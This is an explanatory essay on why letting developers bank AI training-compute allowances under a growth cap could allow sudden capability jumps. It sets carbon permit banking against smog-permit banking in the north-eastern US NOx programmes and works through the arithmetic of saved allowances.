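# Why saved AI training allowances can produce capability jumps when saved emissions permits do little harm

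## Training allowances, growth caps and the right to save

A growth cap on artificial intelligence limits how much larger or more capable the biggest AI systems may become from one year to the next. A regulator could enforce it by giving every AI developer a yearly allowance of computing for training its models. If developers could keep what they do not use, as carbon markets generally allow, one could save its allowance for three years and use it all on a single training run. The developer would stay within its total allowance, but the resulting system could be far more capable than anything a single year's allowance would have produced, which is the kind of sudden jump the cap was meant to prevent. Factories and power companies regularly save carbon permits with little harm to the climate, because warming depends mostly on how much carbon dioxide has built up, and a tonne released a few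 years late adds about as much to that total as a tonne released on time. The usual explanation for the difference is that the danger from AI depends on the most capable system in existence rather than on the total computing used.

That explanation depends on several assumptions, none of them obvious. A larger run has to produce noticeably more capability. Developers have to prefer waiting to training now, in an industry where waiting puts them at a disadvantage, and they need enough chips to use three years of allowance at once. One large step also has to be more dangerous than several small ones that end in the same place. The allowance in the story also combines two ideas, growth caps for AI and permits that firms can save, which have mostly been proposed by different people with different aims.

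### What an allowance would count

Training an AI model means repeatedly running it on data and adjusting the numbers inside it until its output improves. The unit of this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Because these totals are so large, people in the field often use orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. The frontier consists of the most capable systems at a given time. In January 2026, *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) put the training compute of frontier systems close to 10²⁷ FLOP.

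Using a finished model to answer questions also takes computing, which engineers call inference and count separately. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI, with about 2.5 billion prompts a day, uses roughly another 10²⁷ FLOP on it each year. The distinction matters for saving because a company can use saved inference to serve more customers later, but it can use saved training compute to build a bigger model.

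A model's capability depends only partly on compute. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations, so a fixed cap on raw FLOP gets looser every year. Effective compute is an attempt to count both training compute and these efficiency gains by multiplying them together.

### Caps, permits and banking

Cap-and-trade is the standard way to limit emissions through a market. A regulator decides how much pollution it will accept in a year and divides that amount into permits, or allowances. Each company must hold enough permits to cover its emissions or pay a heavy penalty. A company with spare permits can sell them to one that needs more. Most large carbon markets also let companies save unused permits for later years, which is called banking.

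Regulators can auction emissions permits or give them away. One simple way to give them away is grandfathering, which Bornstein and Bedi write as A = γ × H, where A is a company's new allowance, H is what it emitted in some past period, and γ is a factor between zero and one, so that allowances shrink over the years. A growth cap on AI training would need a factor above one, because its proponents want training runs to grow more slowly, not to get smaller each year. Allowances would therefore rise.

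Saving allowances also has different effects under a ceiling and a growth cap. A ceiling sets a level that no system may ever exceed. If it applies to each model, saving is harmless, because a developer with ten years of unused allowance still may not train anything above that level. A growth cap controls only when developers may reach each level, so letting them save allowances lets them change that timing.

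### Proposals to limit growth

The idea of a growth cap comes partly from the AI industry itself. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever described two ways the leading developers might coordinate as AI systems became far more capable than people. Major governments could set up a project that many of the existing efforts would join, or there could be a collective agreement, backed by a new international organisation, that growth in frontier capability be "limited to a certain rate per year".

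They gave no number and did not say how anyone would measure capability, although they thought that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" towards making oversight workable. The wording also leaves unclear whether unused growth could be saved, so that a frontier that stood still for one year could advance by two years' worth in the next. A limit on the rate in each separate year would rule that out, while a limit on the average rate would allow it. The post was so general that it had no need to specify which was meant.

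*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had already proposed a much more definite version that spring. It said that from 2020 until 2050 humanity should hold the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, which is a factor of about 1.58, or a doubling every 18 months. The number came from Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps records of training runs. At the time, runs were growing by about 0.5 OOMs a year, a rate that would have produced a 100,000-fold increase in ten years. Under the target, the same increase would have taken 25 years.

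The proposal was modeled on the 2°C target in the Paris climate agreement. The post's author admired that target as a rallying point, a clear number that governments, companies and campaigners could all adopt while disagreeing about policy and even about reasons. The 0.2 figure was meant to serve the same purpose, so the post deliberately includes no enforcement scheme or permits. One reader objected in the comments, with good reason, that climate targets do not set a fixed temperature rise per decade. The 2°C target is a ceiling, whereas the AI target is a rate of growth.

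The post does contain a yearly limit for each model. It starts from 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 and adds 0.2 OOMs every year:

| Year | Largest permitted training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.00 × 10²⁴ |
| 2026 | 6.31 × 10²⁴ |
| 2029 | 2.51 × 10²⁵ |
| 2032 | 1.00 × 10²⁶ |
| 2037 | 1.00 × 10²⁷ |
| 2050 | 3.98 × 10²⁹ |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after training it with an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This schedule would have delayed it until March 2029. Bornstein and Bedi describe runs close to 10²⁷ FLOP at the start of 2026, which the schedule would not have allowed until 2037. The target failed completely as a description of where AI was heading, but it remains the clearest statement of what a numerical growth cap would look like.

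The starting date was also disputed. The author fixed the schedule to 1 January 2022 because, if the limit started from the day of the negotiations, anyone who wanted a looser limit could get one by stalling. A commenter replied that no developer without its own GPT-4 would agree to be second class until 2029. Carbon regulators face a similar dispute, since grandfathering also rewards whoever emitted the most in the base year.

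Under this design, developers would have no unused allowance to save, because the limit applies to each model and depends only on the calendar. A developer that trained nothing for five years could come back with a run ten times larger than its last one, because the limit would have risen in the meantime, but it could not exceed the current limit. Training in instalments would not get around this, because the proposed measure, which the post calls the effective training footprint, counts the FLOP that went into any earlier model on which a new one builds. The measure also scales a model's footprint up when a new method makes training more efficient, so it is a form of effective compute.

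A yearly budget instead gives each developer an amount of compute equal to that year's figure in the table. If every developer uses its budget in the year it receives it, the largest possible run each year is the same size as before. If developers can save, a run can exceed that year's figure by an amount that depends on how long they save and how fast the allowances grow. So the problem in the opening example arises when a growth cap is written as a quantity of compute that developers own and may use when they like.

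### Permits for machines

The most elaborate recent plan for slowing AI down uses permits. The AI Futures Project published the plan in its scenario *AI 2040* in July 2026, a year after its widely read forecast *AI 2027*. In the plan, called Plan A, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, make AI research public, and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends Plan A but does not predict that it will happen.

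Sources disagree about how fast Plan A would let computing grow. In the summary of 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, nations cap growth "at one doubling per year via compute cap-and-trade". *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, quotes the scenario itself, in which the participating countries agree to "cap their total robot and compute production at 'only' 4x annual growth", which is two doublings a year. The scenario's own wording should take precedence, but the two figures may describe different things. The summary mentions GDP growth of about 85% by 2032–33 just before it describes the cap, so the single doubling may refer to the economy as a whole.

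Either way, the permits cover the building of machines. In 2032 the scenario gives the United States a cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion chips, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. The reviewer expected a higher price and thought the robot cap would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A per-person limit would cut into China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many each country already had. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports the plan's suggestion for consumer hardware: if production of consumer chips looked likely to reach about twice its present level, governments might need to bring those chips into cap-and-trade, redesign them so that they cannot train AI, or do some of each.

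Chips keep computing for years after they are built, so Plan A's permits to build them cap how fast the stock of hardware grows. Critics already dispute whether that growing stock would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. A country that saved its permits and used them together would get a surge of new hardware, but what its companies could then train would depend on the deal's other rules. Under one of those rules, Plan A stops nearly all further growth in AI ability for at least some years, starting around 2035, when AI matches top human experts at almost every task.

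Two of its authors, Larsen and Dean, have since proposed a simpler plan for the near term in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They describe the plan, published in November, as a concrete proposal for "pacing the frontier", a phrase from the title of a July 2026 letter. AI companies would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to verify. They would then limit the share of compute used to make AI more capable. In an example disclosure, research and development on capabilities takes 64% of a company's compute. Larsen and Dean estimate that a limit of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year.

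A limit on shares gives developers no stock of FLOP to save. It also doesn't cap growth directly, since 15% of a company's chips provides more computing whenever the company buys more chips. A developer that stays under 15% in March has no obvious claim to 25% in April, unless the rule averages over a long period. Larsen and Dean also put idle chips in a separate category, where unused hours are recorded as unused and earn no credit. Drafters would still have to choose the averaging period carefully, because averaging the share over three years would bring back much of the problem.

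### Permits carried over from carbon

In February 2026, the World Economic Forum published Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, the closest match to the opening example. Christoph argues for regulating compute on practical grounds. Cloud companies already meter it by the hour of chip time, so an inspector can check it much like smoke from a chimney, whereas judging what a model can do involves a good deal of opinion.

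In Christoph's scheme, a regulator first uses compute thresholds and other signs of capability to decide which training runs count as high-stakes. It then caps the total compute available for those runs in a given period and issues tradable permits in units of compute. The permits are also risk-weighted. Independent evaluators assess a developer's safeguards, and their findings set a multiplier on the number of permits the developer needs for each unit of compute. Suppose a developer plans a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. With a multiplier of 0.5, it would need permits for only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and with a multiplier of 2, it would need permits for 2 × 10²⁶. Random audits and rising penalties would deter cheating.

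The safety incentive is attractive, but the scheme does little to control the size of any one run. Permits are tradable, so a rich enough developer could buy most of a period's supply and use it all on a single model, limited only by the cap on the period's total. If permits from earlier periods stayed valid, the developer could exceed even that limit. Christoph does not mention banking, so his article leaves open whether they would. He does warn against pushing the comparison with carbon too far, because "compute is not harm", and he expects developers to try splitting their work into pieces small enough to escape the thresholds. A developer that saved permits would be doing the opposite, combining allowances that the regulator had meant to keep separate.

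Bornstein and Bedi propose giving every company above a certain size free "AI Allowances", denominated in units of power, which it could use, sell or bank for later years. They are concerned mainly with the electricity AI consumes and with its cost shutting out universities and small companies, and less with catastrophic risk. The allowances would cover only inference for customers. Bornstein and Bedi considered capping all the computing used in AI development but rejected this as harsh, unrealistic and bad for research.

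In their mathematical model of what a right to save would change, a company chooses how many FLOP, x, to use in a year. More computing improves performance, so the company's losses shrink in proportion to 1/x^k, where k is a positive constant, but each FLOP costs an amount a. With no regulation, the company does best at x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If it can buy and sell allowance at a price b per FLOP, each FLOP it uses also takes up allowance that it had to buy or could have sold. The real cost of a FLOP is then a + b, and the best choice falls to x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). If k is 1 and the allowance price b is three times the running cost a, the company cuts its computing in half.

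The size of the company's own allowance does not affect that answer. A company with a small allowance buys more and a company with a large one sells the rest, so only the price limits how much computing each uses. The proof also covers a single year, and Bornstein and Bedi note that they leave out banking, or saving allowances for later, for that reason. In a one-year model, a company with spare allowance can only sell it. Over several years, the company could keep it instead, and would weigh today's price against what the allowance might be worth later. The company, or even the whole industry, could then use more computing in a later year than that year's supply of allowances would cover. The theorem shows that companies use less computing under the scheme than without it, but not how they would spread that use over the years if they could save allowances.

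A clause that lets companies save allowances hardly matters for inference. A company that spent three years of saved AI Allowances at once would answer an unusually large number of questions that year, but with the same models as before. In a scheme for training, the same clause would permit the large run in the opening example.

None of these proposals combines training permits with a rule about saving them. Christoph proposes permits for training runs but no rule about saving them, while Bornstein and Bedi include a rule about saving but deliberately exclude training. Existing law is even further from combining them. The European Union's AI Act uses a count of FLOP to help decide which models need closer supervision, but it gives developers no allowance to save. The savable training allowance is therefore hypothetical, but it is not far-fetched, because saving permits, known as banking,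 is a standard part of the carbon markets that people now copy for AI. Bornstein and Bedi include it as a single line in their outline of how their scheme would run each year.

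## Why saved permits matter little for carbon and more for smog

A permit market with banking limits firms' total emissions but lets them choose when to emit. How much harm the timing can do depends on the pollutant. Economists call carbon dioxide a stock pollutant because the damage comes from the accumulated total. The nitrogen oxides behind summer smog are a flow pollutant, which means the damage depends on how much is being emitted at the time. Coal-fired power stations emit both, so the two can be compared at the same source.

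### Carbon dioxide and the running total

In 2009 several groups of climate scientists reported that global warming rises almost linearly with the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. This is partly because opposing effects happen to roughly cancel over the range of warming that policymakers consider. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before. But as emissions mount, the oceans and forests absorb a smaller share of each new tonne, and the deep ocean draws less heat away from the surface.

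In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, estimated that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted causes 0.45°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. Piers Forster and colleagues, who update the IPCC's main indicators every year, kept that estimate in their 2025 edition and revised related figures. They estimated that people could emit about 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2025 and still have an even chance of holding warming to 1.5°C. That is roughly three years of emissions at the present rate. Scientists can give such a budget as a single number because the timing of emissions makes so little difference to warming.

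Suppose a very large emitter receives permits for 200 million tonnes a year for five years. It can use them as they arrive, or it can save the first four years' worth and release the whole billion tonnes in the fifth. At the IPCC's central slope, a billion tonnes adds 0.00045°C:

| End of year | Warming if it emits steadily (°C) | Warming if it saves until year 5 (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0 |
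| 2 | 0.00018 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.00027 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.00036 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.00045 | 0.00045 |

From the fifth year on, the two paths are practically the same. Before that, the saver's path is a little cooler. The differences over the first four years add up to 0.0009 degree-years, compared with about 0.045 degree-years from a century of the full warming, so saving reduces total exposure by about 2%. An emitter that borrowed from future permits and released everything in the first year would increase it by the same 2%. The climate actually takes around a decade to show most of a tonne's effect, but that delay applies to both paths and only makes the difference between them more gradual.

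The calculation depends on the emitter using all its permits whether or not it can bank them. If a regulator issues more permits than emitters need, banking lets them use spare permits years later that would otherwise expire. Saving then adds to total emissions, and the total is what matters for a stock pollutant. The underlying mistake is that the cap is too high, and the regulator can correct it by issuing fewer permits later.

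### What a saved carbon permit should be worth

Timing still matters a little. Most economists give less weight to a loss the later it comes, and natural processes slowly take carbon dioxide out of the air, so a tonne released in 2030 and a tonne released in 2035 do not do exactly equal harm. Leiby and Rubin (2001), in *Intertemporal permit trading for the control of greenhouse gas emissions*, worked out how permits should exchange across years to allow for this. They treat greenhouse gases as the simpler case of a more general model, in which a pollutant can do stock and flow damage at once. To reach the best path of emissions, they show, a regulator needs both the right total number of permits and the right exchange rate between years. For greenhouse gases, that rate is

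annual rate = D/V − δ

where D is the damage that one extra tonne in the air does this year, V is the present value of all the damage that tonne will do from now on, and δ is the share of the gas that nature removes each year. When the rate is positive, saved permits should grow, like money in a savings account. When it is negative, they should shrink.

Suppose D is $2, the discount rate is 3% and natural processes remove 1% of the gas each year. If the damage from a tonne in the air stays at $2 a year, V is $2 divided by 0.04, or $50. D/V is then 4%, and the rate is 3%. A firm that saved 100 permits for five years should get back about 116, because it has delayed the damage. But a tonne may do more harm in a hotter and richer world. If D rises by 2% a year, V doubles to $100 and the rate drops to 1%, so the 100 permits become about 105. If D rises by 3.5% a year, faster than the discount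 rate, the rate turns slightly negative and the firm should get back only about 98.

The effect of natural removal is clearest when all the harm lies in the future, for example if serious damage begins only when the world passes a threshold decades from now. D is then zero today, and the formula reduces to minus δ. A saved permit should therefore lose 1% of its value every year, because a tonne released early would have had more time to leave the air before the world reached the threshold.

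A single removal rate, δ, describes carbon dioxide rather poorly. The oceans and plants take up about half of what people emit fairly soon, but part of the rest stays in the air for thousands of years. Temperature falls even less than the concentration, because the slow warming of the oceans offsets much of the decline. The straight-line relationship between cumulative emissions and warming suggests that δ should be close to zero where the damage comes from warming, but Leiby and Rubin wrote eight years before its discovery.

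Akao and Managi (2008), in *A Tradable Permit System in an Intertemporal Economy*, reached a similar conclusion by looking at permit prices. A firm will hold a permit as an investment only if it expects the price to rise at least as fast as the market interest rate. The efficient price, which reflects the damage from emissions, need not rise at that rate. A regulator can make up the difference by paying interest in permits, at a rate equal to the market interest rate minus the growth rate of the efficient price. If the market rate is 5% and the efficient price rises by 2% a year, 100 saved permits should become 103 after a year.

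Akao and Managi argue that the interest rate on saved permits should not be zero, even for global warming. The case for a zero rate is that the effects of today's emissions take more than half a century to appear, while a permit scheme plans only a few years ahead, so only total emissions over the planning period would matter. They reply that later generations are affected by the concentration of the gas in the air, not by total emissions. The straight-line relationship between total emissions and warming weakens their argument, since warming follows total emissions more closely than it follows the concentration. The rate should still not be zero, however, because of discounting.

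In practice, nobody knows the efficient price decades ahead. A regulator that did could simply charge it as a tax, as Akao and Managi point out. They suggest a permit bank that would record each firm's savings in money and pay the market interest rate on them, so that the regulator would not have to choose a rate. But they also found that the market could then settle on many different paths. Ordinary carbon markets instead let firms use saved permits one for one, which, on the numbers above, is wrong by a few percent a year at most.

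The speed of warming also matters. Forests, farms and coastal towns can adapt better to a degree of warming over two centuries than over fifty years, so a sudden burst of emissions does some harm that a steady release would not. In the example, the saver adds 0.00045°C in the fifth year, compared with 0.00009°C under steady emissions. Human activity has recently warmed the planet by about 0.027°C a year, so the burst raises that year's warming by a little over 1%. A single emitter would have to save an enormous number of permits for this to become a serious objection to banking.

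### Pollution that does its harm at once

Ground-level ozone, the main ingredient of summer smog, forms when nitrogen oxides react with organic vapours in sunlight. It aggravates asthma and can permanently damage the lungs. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's report *NOx Budget Trading Program* (2006), ozone usually builds up during a hot day, peaks in the afternoon and drops in the evening. Wind can carry the pollution hundreds of miles, but one summer's nitrogen oxides do not add to the next summer's smog, so a power station that emitted less in 2000 did not reduce the smog in 2002.

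Saving permits increases total harm when damage grows faster than emissions. If each ton did the same damage in any season, saving would only move harm from one summer to another. But suppose damage grows with the square of a season's emissions, and the budget is 100 tons in each of two seasons. If firms emit 100 tons both times, the damage is 100² + 100², or 20,000 units. If they save 10 tons and emit 90 and then 110, the damage rises to 20,200 units, an increase of only 1%. Saving 50 tons raises it by 25%, and saving the entire first season's budget doubles it.

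Saving a few permits therefore does little extra harm even for a flow pollutant, and it can be worth a lot to firms. A company whose nuclear plant breaks down in July may have to burn far more coal for a month, and a few saved permits would spare it a very expensive emergency. Saving many permits does much more harm, because the extra damage grows with the square of the amount of pollution moved from one period to another.

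Catherine Kling and Jonathan Rubin showed in 1997 that firms free to bank and borrow permits will often emit too much in the early years and too little later, because they discount future costs and so prefer to delay cleaning up. Complete freedom is not generally the best policy, but neither is a ban, which would also prevent useful transfers. They proposed letting firms move permits between years at an adjusted exchange rate, with a charge for borrowing. Akao and Managi list this paper among several that found bankable permits inefficient without an appropriate interest rate.

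For flow pollution, they also give a simple rule for cases where the harm of one more ton rises by a constant γ percent for every 1% increase in pollution. The interest rate on saved permits should be the discount rate minus γ times the growth rate of the efficient level of pollution. In the squared example above, γ is 1. If the discount rate is 3% and the efficient level falls by 4% a year, the interest rate should be 7%, because a saved permit will cover a ton in a cleaner year, when one more ton does less harm. If the efficient level instead rose by 10% a year, the rate would be minus 7%, and savers should lose permits. This second case seldom comes up for pollution, because caps normally fall. A growth cap on AI training would rise every year, so the second case would be the relevant one if the danger from AI behaves like flow damage at all.

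### The hot-summer problem in the Northeast

Regulators in the north-eastern United States have had to deal with saved smog permits. From 1999 to 2002, nine states and the District of Columbia limited the nitrogen oxides that power stations and large factories could emit between May and September, although Maryland and the District joined late. Each permit covered one US ton (about 907 kilograms), and firms could save unused permits for later summers.

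EPA's *Progressive Flow Control in the OTC NOx Budget Program* (2004), a review of those four seasons, explains that the states worried firms would save permits in mild years and use them in a hot one, when air conditioning drove power stations to full output. Ozone also tends to be worst in hot weather. Total emissions over the years would stay within the limit, but the air would be dangerous in the hot summer, when people most needed the limit.

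The states let firms save as many permits as they wanted, but applied a discount called progressive flow control whenever the total saved in the region exceeded 10% of a season's budget. They chose 10% after estimating how much more coal, oil and gas the region's power stations might have to burn if nuclear plants were out of service. Above that level, firms could use part of their savings at one permit per ton, but had to use two permits per ton for the rest.

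EPA illustrates the rule with a budget of 300,000 permits and a bank of 35,000, or 11.7% of the budget. Ten percent of the budget is 30,000, which is about 86% of the bank, so every firm may use 86% of its saved permits at full value. A firm with 1,000 saved permits can use 860 of them to cover 860 tons. The other 140 cover only 70 tons, for a total of 930.

The penalty is mild when the bank is just over the limit and grows with the bank, but it never stops firms from spending their savings. Under the formula, a bank over the limit can cover emissions equal to half its size plus 5% of the budget. In EPA's example that comes to 32,500 tons, only 2,500 fewer than without the rule. If firms had saved a full year's budget, they could still have emitted 55% more than the budget in one summer.

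The discount also depended on how many permits other firms saved. EPA counted the region's savings after each season and then announced the ratio for the next one, so a firm deciding whether to save a permit did not yet know what it would be worth. When EPA designed the larger programme that followed, it considered limiting each firm's savings or giving each its own ratio, but it kept the regional approach, which the north-eastern firms already knew.

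### What the power stations did

The savings grew every year:

| Season | Permits saved by the end | Share of earlier savings usable at full value | Permits used at two per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 43,585 | no discount yet | none |
| 2000 | 60,589 | 50% | 1,822 |
| 2001 | 78,746 | 36% | 9,874 |
| 2002 | 94,163 | 27% | 14,809 |

The first year's figure was high partly because the states had given firms extra permits for cutting emissions early, in 1997 and 1998. By the end of 2002, the bank exceeded 40% of a season's budget. Going into the summer of 2002, the last of the four seasons, firms held enough saved permits to emit about 50,000 tons over the budget even after the discount, but emissions stayed well below the budget in every season.

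EPA did not credit the discount with this apparent success, because too much else was happening at the same time. States were joining in stages, and everyone knew that a federal programme would soon replace the regional one. The agency concluded that the rule had little effect on emissions and did little harm to the market. The discount was meant for a crisis, and none occurred during the four seasons, so they provide almost no evidence of whether it would have worked in a bad summer.

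Firms used about 26,500 permits at the penalty rate, even though the region had permits to spare. EPA traced most of these to the changeover to the federal programme in 2003, when the states retired all the old permits. Most states gave firms some new permits in exchange for old ones, but none accepted permits issued for 1999. Pennsylvania also refused its firms' permits from 2000, and Maryland ignored all saved permits. A firm whose permits were about to become worthless lost nothing by handing in two at a time, and could keep its newer ones. This explains about 23,900 of the 26,500.

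The expiry date, an obvious way to stop firms from hoarding permits, gave them a reason to use up their old ones, whether or not they faced a penalty for it. Pollution did not surge, because firms used the old permits in place of new ones. If they had wanted to emit more that summer, the same deadline would have encouraged them to do it all at once.

The remaining 2,600 or so permits seem to have had little to do with smog either. EPA called the practical effect of the rule "somewhat arbitrary". Leaving out the expiring permits, it found 55 transactions at the penalty rate, with a median of six permits each, which suggests that many firms found it easier to use two saved permits per ton than to trade them for new ones. In EPA's example, with new permits at $1,000, a firm that needed to cover one more ton could have sold two saved permits, bought a new one and come out $500 to $700 ahead.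 Small industrial firms produced about 6% of the emissions but accounted for about a quarter of these remaining permits, possibly because they had more trouble using the market.

Critics' more basic complaint was that the discount applied to a whole season, while the federal ozone standard used an eight-hour average, so the discount did nothing directly about the few very hot afternoons that cause most concern. A power station could stay within its seasonal permits and still release most of its emissions during one week of bad smog. Firms can shift emissions within any compliance period that is longer than the harmful episode, whether or not they may save permits afterwards. The seasonal budget did help indirectly, because most of the reductions came from equipment fitted to coal plants that ran all the time. EPA found that average and peak daily emissions from a large group of the region's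 power stations both fell by about 30% between 1997–98 and 2002.

### Limits on saved permits since then

The federal programme kept the discount and covered a much larger area. After the 2005 season, firms there had 195,321 saved permits, equal to 37.5% of the next year's budget, so in 2006 a firm with 1,000 saved permits could use them to cover only 635 tons. In 2005, firms used their savings to exceed the year's supply of permits, as the north-eastern states had feared, but by less than 2%. EPA accounts show that they emitted 529,830 tons that summer, while the permits issued for the year, worked out from the same accounts, came to about 521,000. Savings fell by about 12,700 permits, and a third of that fall was due to the discount, which took an extra permit for every ton that firms covered at the penalty rate.

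EPA dropped the discount when the next programme began in 2009. According to EPA's report on 2008, *The NOx Budget Trading Program*, emissions in that final year of the old programme were 9% below the cap, and firms carried over 275,367 unused permits, about half a season's budget. They could use these one for one with no time limit. EPA had apparently decided that firms were unlikely to use so many permits at once, or that the discount was not worth the trouble if they did.

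In 2021 EPA moved power stations in 12 states into a stricter market called Group 3 and left 10 states in the older Group 2. EPA's *Allowance Bank Conversion Fact Sheet* (2021) explains that the agency converted savings from the old market into a limited starting bank for the new one, so that they would not weaken the tighter budgets. EPA compliance figures for the 2021 permits show that Group 2 firms emitted 121,838 tons and ended with 157,360 saved permits, more than enough to cover another season at the same level of emissions. Group 3 firms emitted 114,293 tons and saved 29,500 permits, enough to cover about a quarter of a season.

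The Good Neighbor Plan, which EPA completed in March 2023, went further and put a hard limit on the Group 3 bank. The federal regulations, as published online in the eCFR, require EPA to check the bank every August, starting in 2024. If saved permits exceed 21% of the states' combined budgets for that season, EPA cancels the excess by cutting every account in the same proportion. For example, if budgets totaled 100,000 permits and the bank held 30,000, EPA would cancel 9,000, and a firm with 1,000 saved permits would keep 700. The limit falls to 10.5% in 2030.

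The old discount would have let that same bank cover 20,000 tons, slightly less than the 21,000 under the new limit. But if the bank doubled to 60,000, the discount would allow 35,000 tons, while the new rule would still allow only 21,000. Cancellation therefore sets a fixed cap on how much firms can use from savings in one season, which the two-for-one rule did not. The Plan also addresses the complaint about hot afternoons by requiring large coal plants that emit above a set rate on any single day to give up additional permits, even if their total for the season complies.

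None of this was in force in 2026. On June 27, 2024, five weeks before the first cut to the bank listed in EPA's *Important Dates*, the Supreme Court stayed the Plan for the states and companies that had challenged it. The Court found that EPA had probably failed to answer comments about what would happen to the Plan if some states dropped out, an objection unrelated to saved permits. In November 2024, EPA suspended the Plan everywhere and moved power stations in the last ten states back to Group 2, according to its *Federal Good Neighbor Plan for the 2015 Ozone National Ambient Air Quality* (2024). Permits that those power stations had saved in Group 3 converted one for one.

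According to Harvard EELP's legal tracker, *Air Transport Rules*, EPA announced in March 2025 that it would roll the Plan back, and a month later a federal appeals court put the lawsuits over it on hold. The tracker also lists the agency's first step, a January 2026 proposal to approve eight states' own plans. Meanwhile, firms in Group 2 may keep saved permits until they use or transfer them, according to the copy of the rule in PocketLaw's *Banking and conversion*. The remaining safeguard applies to the use of permits, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires owners in a state whose emissions exceed a set level to hold additional ones.

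Many of the north-eastern power stations were also in the Acid Rain Program, a national market for sulphur dioxide. EPA let them use saved sulphur permits at full value, while some of their saved nitrogen permits counted for only half. Much of the damage from acid rain builds up in soils and lakes over years, although sulphur dioxide also does immediate harm as fine particles. The contrast people draw between AI and emissions also exists between different emissions, because the gases do different kinds of damage. A regulator could not rely on carbon markets to decide whether AI developers may save training allowances, because smog markets would be just as good a precedent for the opposite answer.

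## How saved allowance turns into one large training run

The smog regulators in the Northeast worried about how far saved permits could push one summer's emissions above the budget. The similar worry for AI is how far saved allowance could push one training run above the size the cap was meant to allow that year. Savable training allowances are hypothetical, so the calculations here are illustrative. They assume that every developer receives the same allowance, that the regulator counts only FLOP, and that a developer can spend its entire allowance, including what it has saved, on a single run.

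### Three years of allowance in one run

Suppose a developer spends its full allowance on one run in year 0, and call the size of that run 1. The allowance then grows by a factor g every year, to g in year 1, g² in year 2 and so on. If the developer trains nothing until year n and then spends everything, the size of its run is

g + g² + … + gⁿ = g(gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1)

When g is 1, the allowance never grows and the total is simply n.

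At a growth rate of 0.2 OOMs a year, g is 1.585. The allowances for 2027, 2028 and 2029 are therefore 1.585, 2.512 and 3.981 times the 2026 allowance, or 8.08 times in total. Under the limits in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a developer that trained at the limit in 2026, saved its allowances for 2027 and 2028 and spent everything in 2029 could use 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about twice the target's limit for 2029, and the limit does not reach that level until 2031.

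Saving accounts for only part of the eightfold increase. Without banking, a developer that sat out two years would still receive the year 3 allowance of 3.98, because the allowance kept growing while it waited. Banking multiplies this by 2.03. If the schedule is defined by developers spending each allowance in the year they get it, the run exceeds the schedule by that factor of 2.03.

Saving allowance raises the frontier by less than it raises the developer's own largest run. If rivals kept to the schedule, the largest run by year 2 would be 2.51, so the saver's run of 8.08 in year 3 would raise the frontier by a factor of 3.22. The cap was designed to allow a factor of 1.58 that year, so the frontier would gain about two and a half years of permitted growth in one year. It would rise by the full factor of 8.08 only if every developer had stopped training larger models at the same time.

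After the large run, the saver's account is empty. Its allowance for year 4 is 6.31, too little to beat the model it has just trained, and in year 5 its rivals pass it with runs of 10. If it saves for another three years, its next run will be 32.2, which is 3.98 times its previous one. The annual allowance grows by the same factor over three years. Saving therefore lifts a developer above the schedule once and can keep it there, but it does not make its runs grow faster from then on. If several developers saved in rotation, with one making a large run each year, the frontier would jump once and then go back to rising by a factor of 1.58 a year, at about twice the level the regulator had planned.

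A developer can save allowance for a large run while continuing to train models. If it used half its allowance in each of years 1 and 2 and saved the rest, it could do a run of 6.03 in year 3, about one and a half times the schedule. It would have new models to sell in the meantime, though each would be half the permitted size.

Growth in the allowance also limits what patience can achieve. Dividing the total by the allowance for year n gives

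excess = 1 + 1/g + 1/g² + … + 1/gⁿ⁻¹ = [g/(g − 1)] × (1 − 1/gⁿ)

When g is above 1, the last bracket is always less than one, so the excess can never exceed g/(g − 1), however long the developer saves. At 0.2 OOMs a year, that limit is 2.71. The excess is 2.03 after three years of saving, 2.44 after five and 2.68 after ten. The later years add little because allowances grow so much that, by year 10, the allowance from year 1 is less than 2% of the current one. Even a developer that saved forever would get only about 2.2 years ahead of the schedule.

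### Strict caps and loose caps

The value of a bank depends heavily on how fast the cap lets runs grow. After three years of saving, the figures are:

| Yearly growth, g | Total saved and spent | Allowed by waiting alone | Excess added by the bank | Highest excess possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | no limit |
| 1.585 | 8.08 | 3.98 | 2.03 | 2.71 |
| 2 | 14 | 8 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 4 | 84 | 64 | 1.31 | 1.33 |

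When the allowance doesn't grow, the whole jump comes from saving, since a developer gains nothing by waiting. With fourfold annual growth, almost all of the jump comes from waiting, and 64 of the total 84 would be available without any right to save. Three years of saving would then put the developer only about ten weeks ahead of the schedule, compared with a year and a half under the 0.2 OOM rate.

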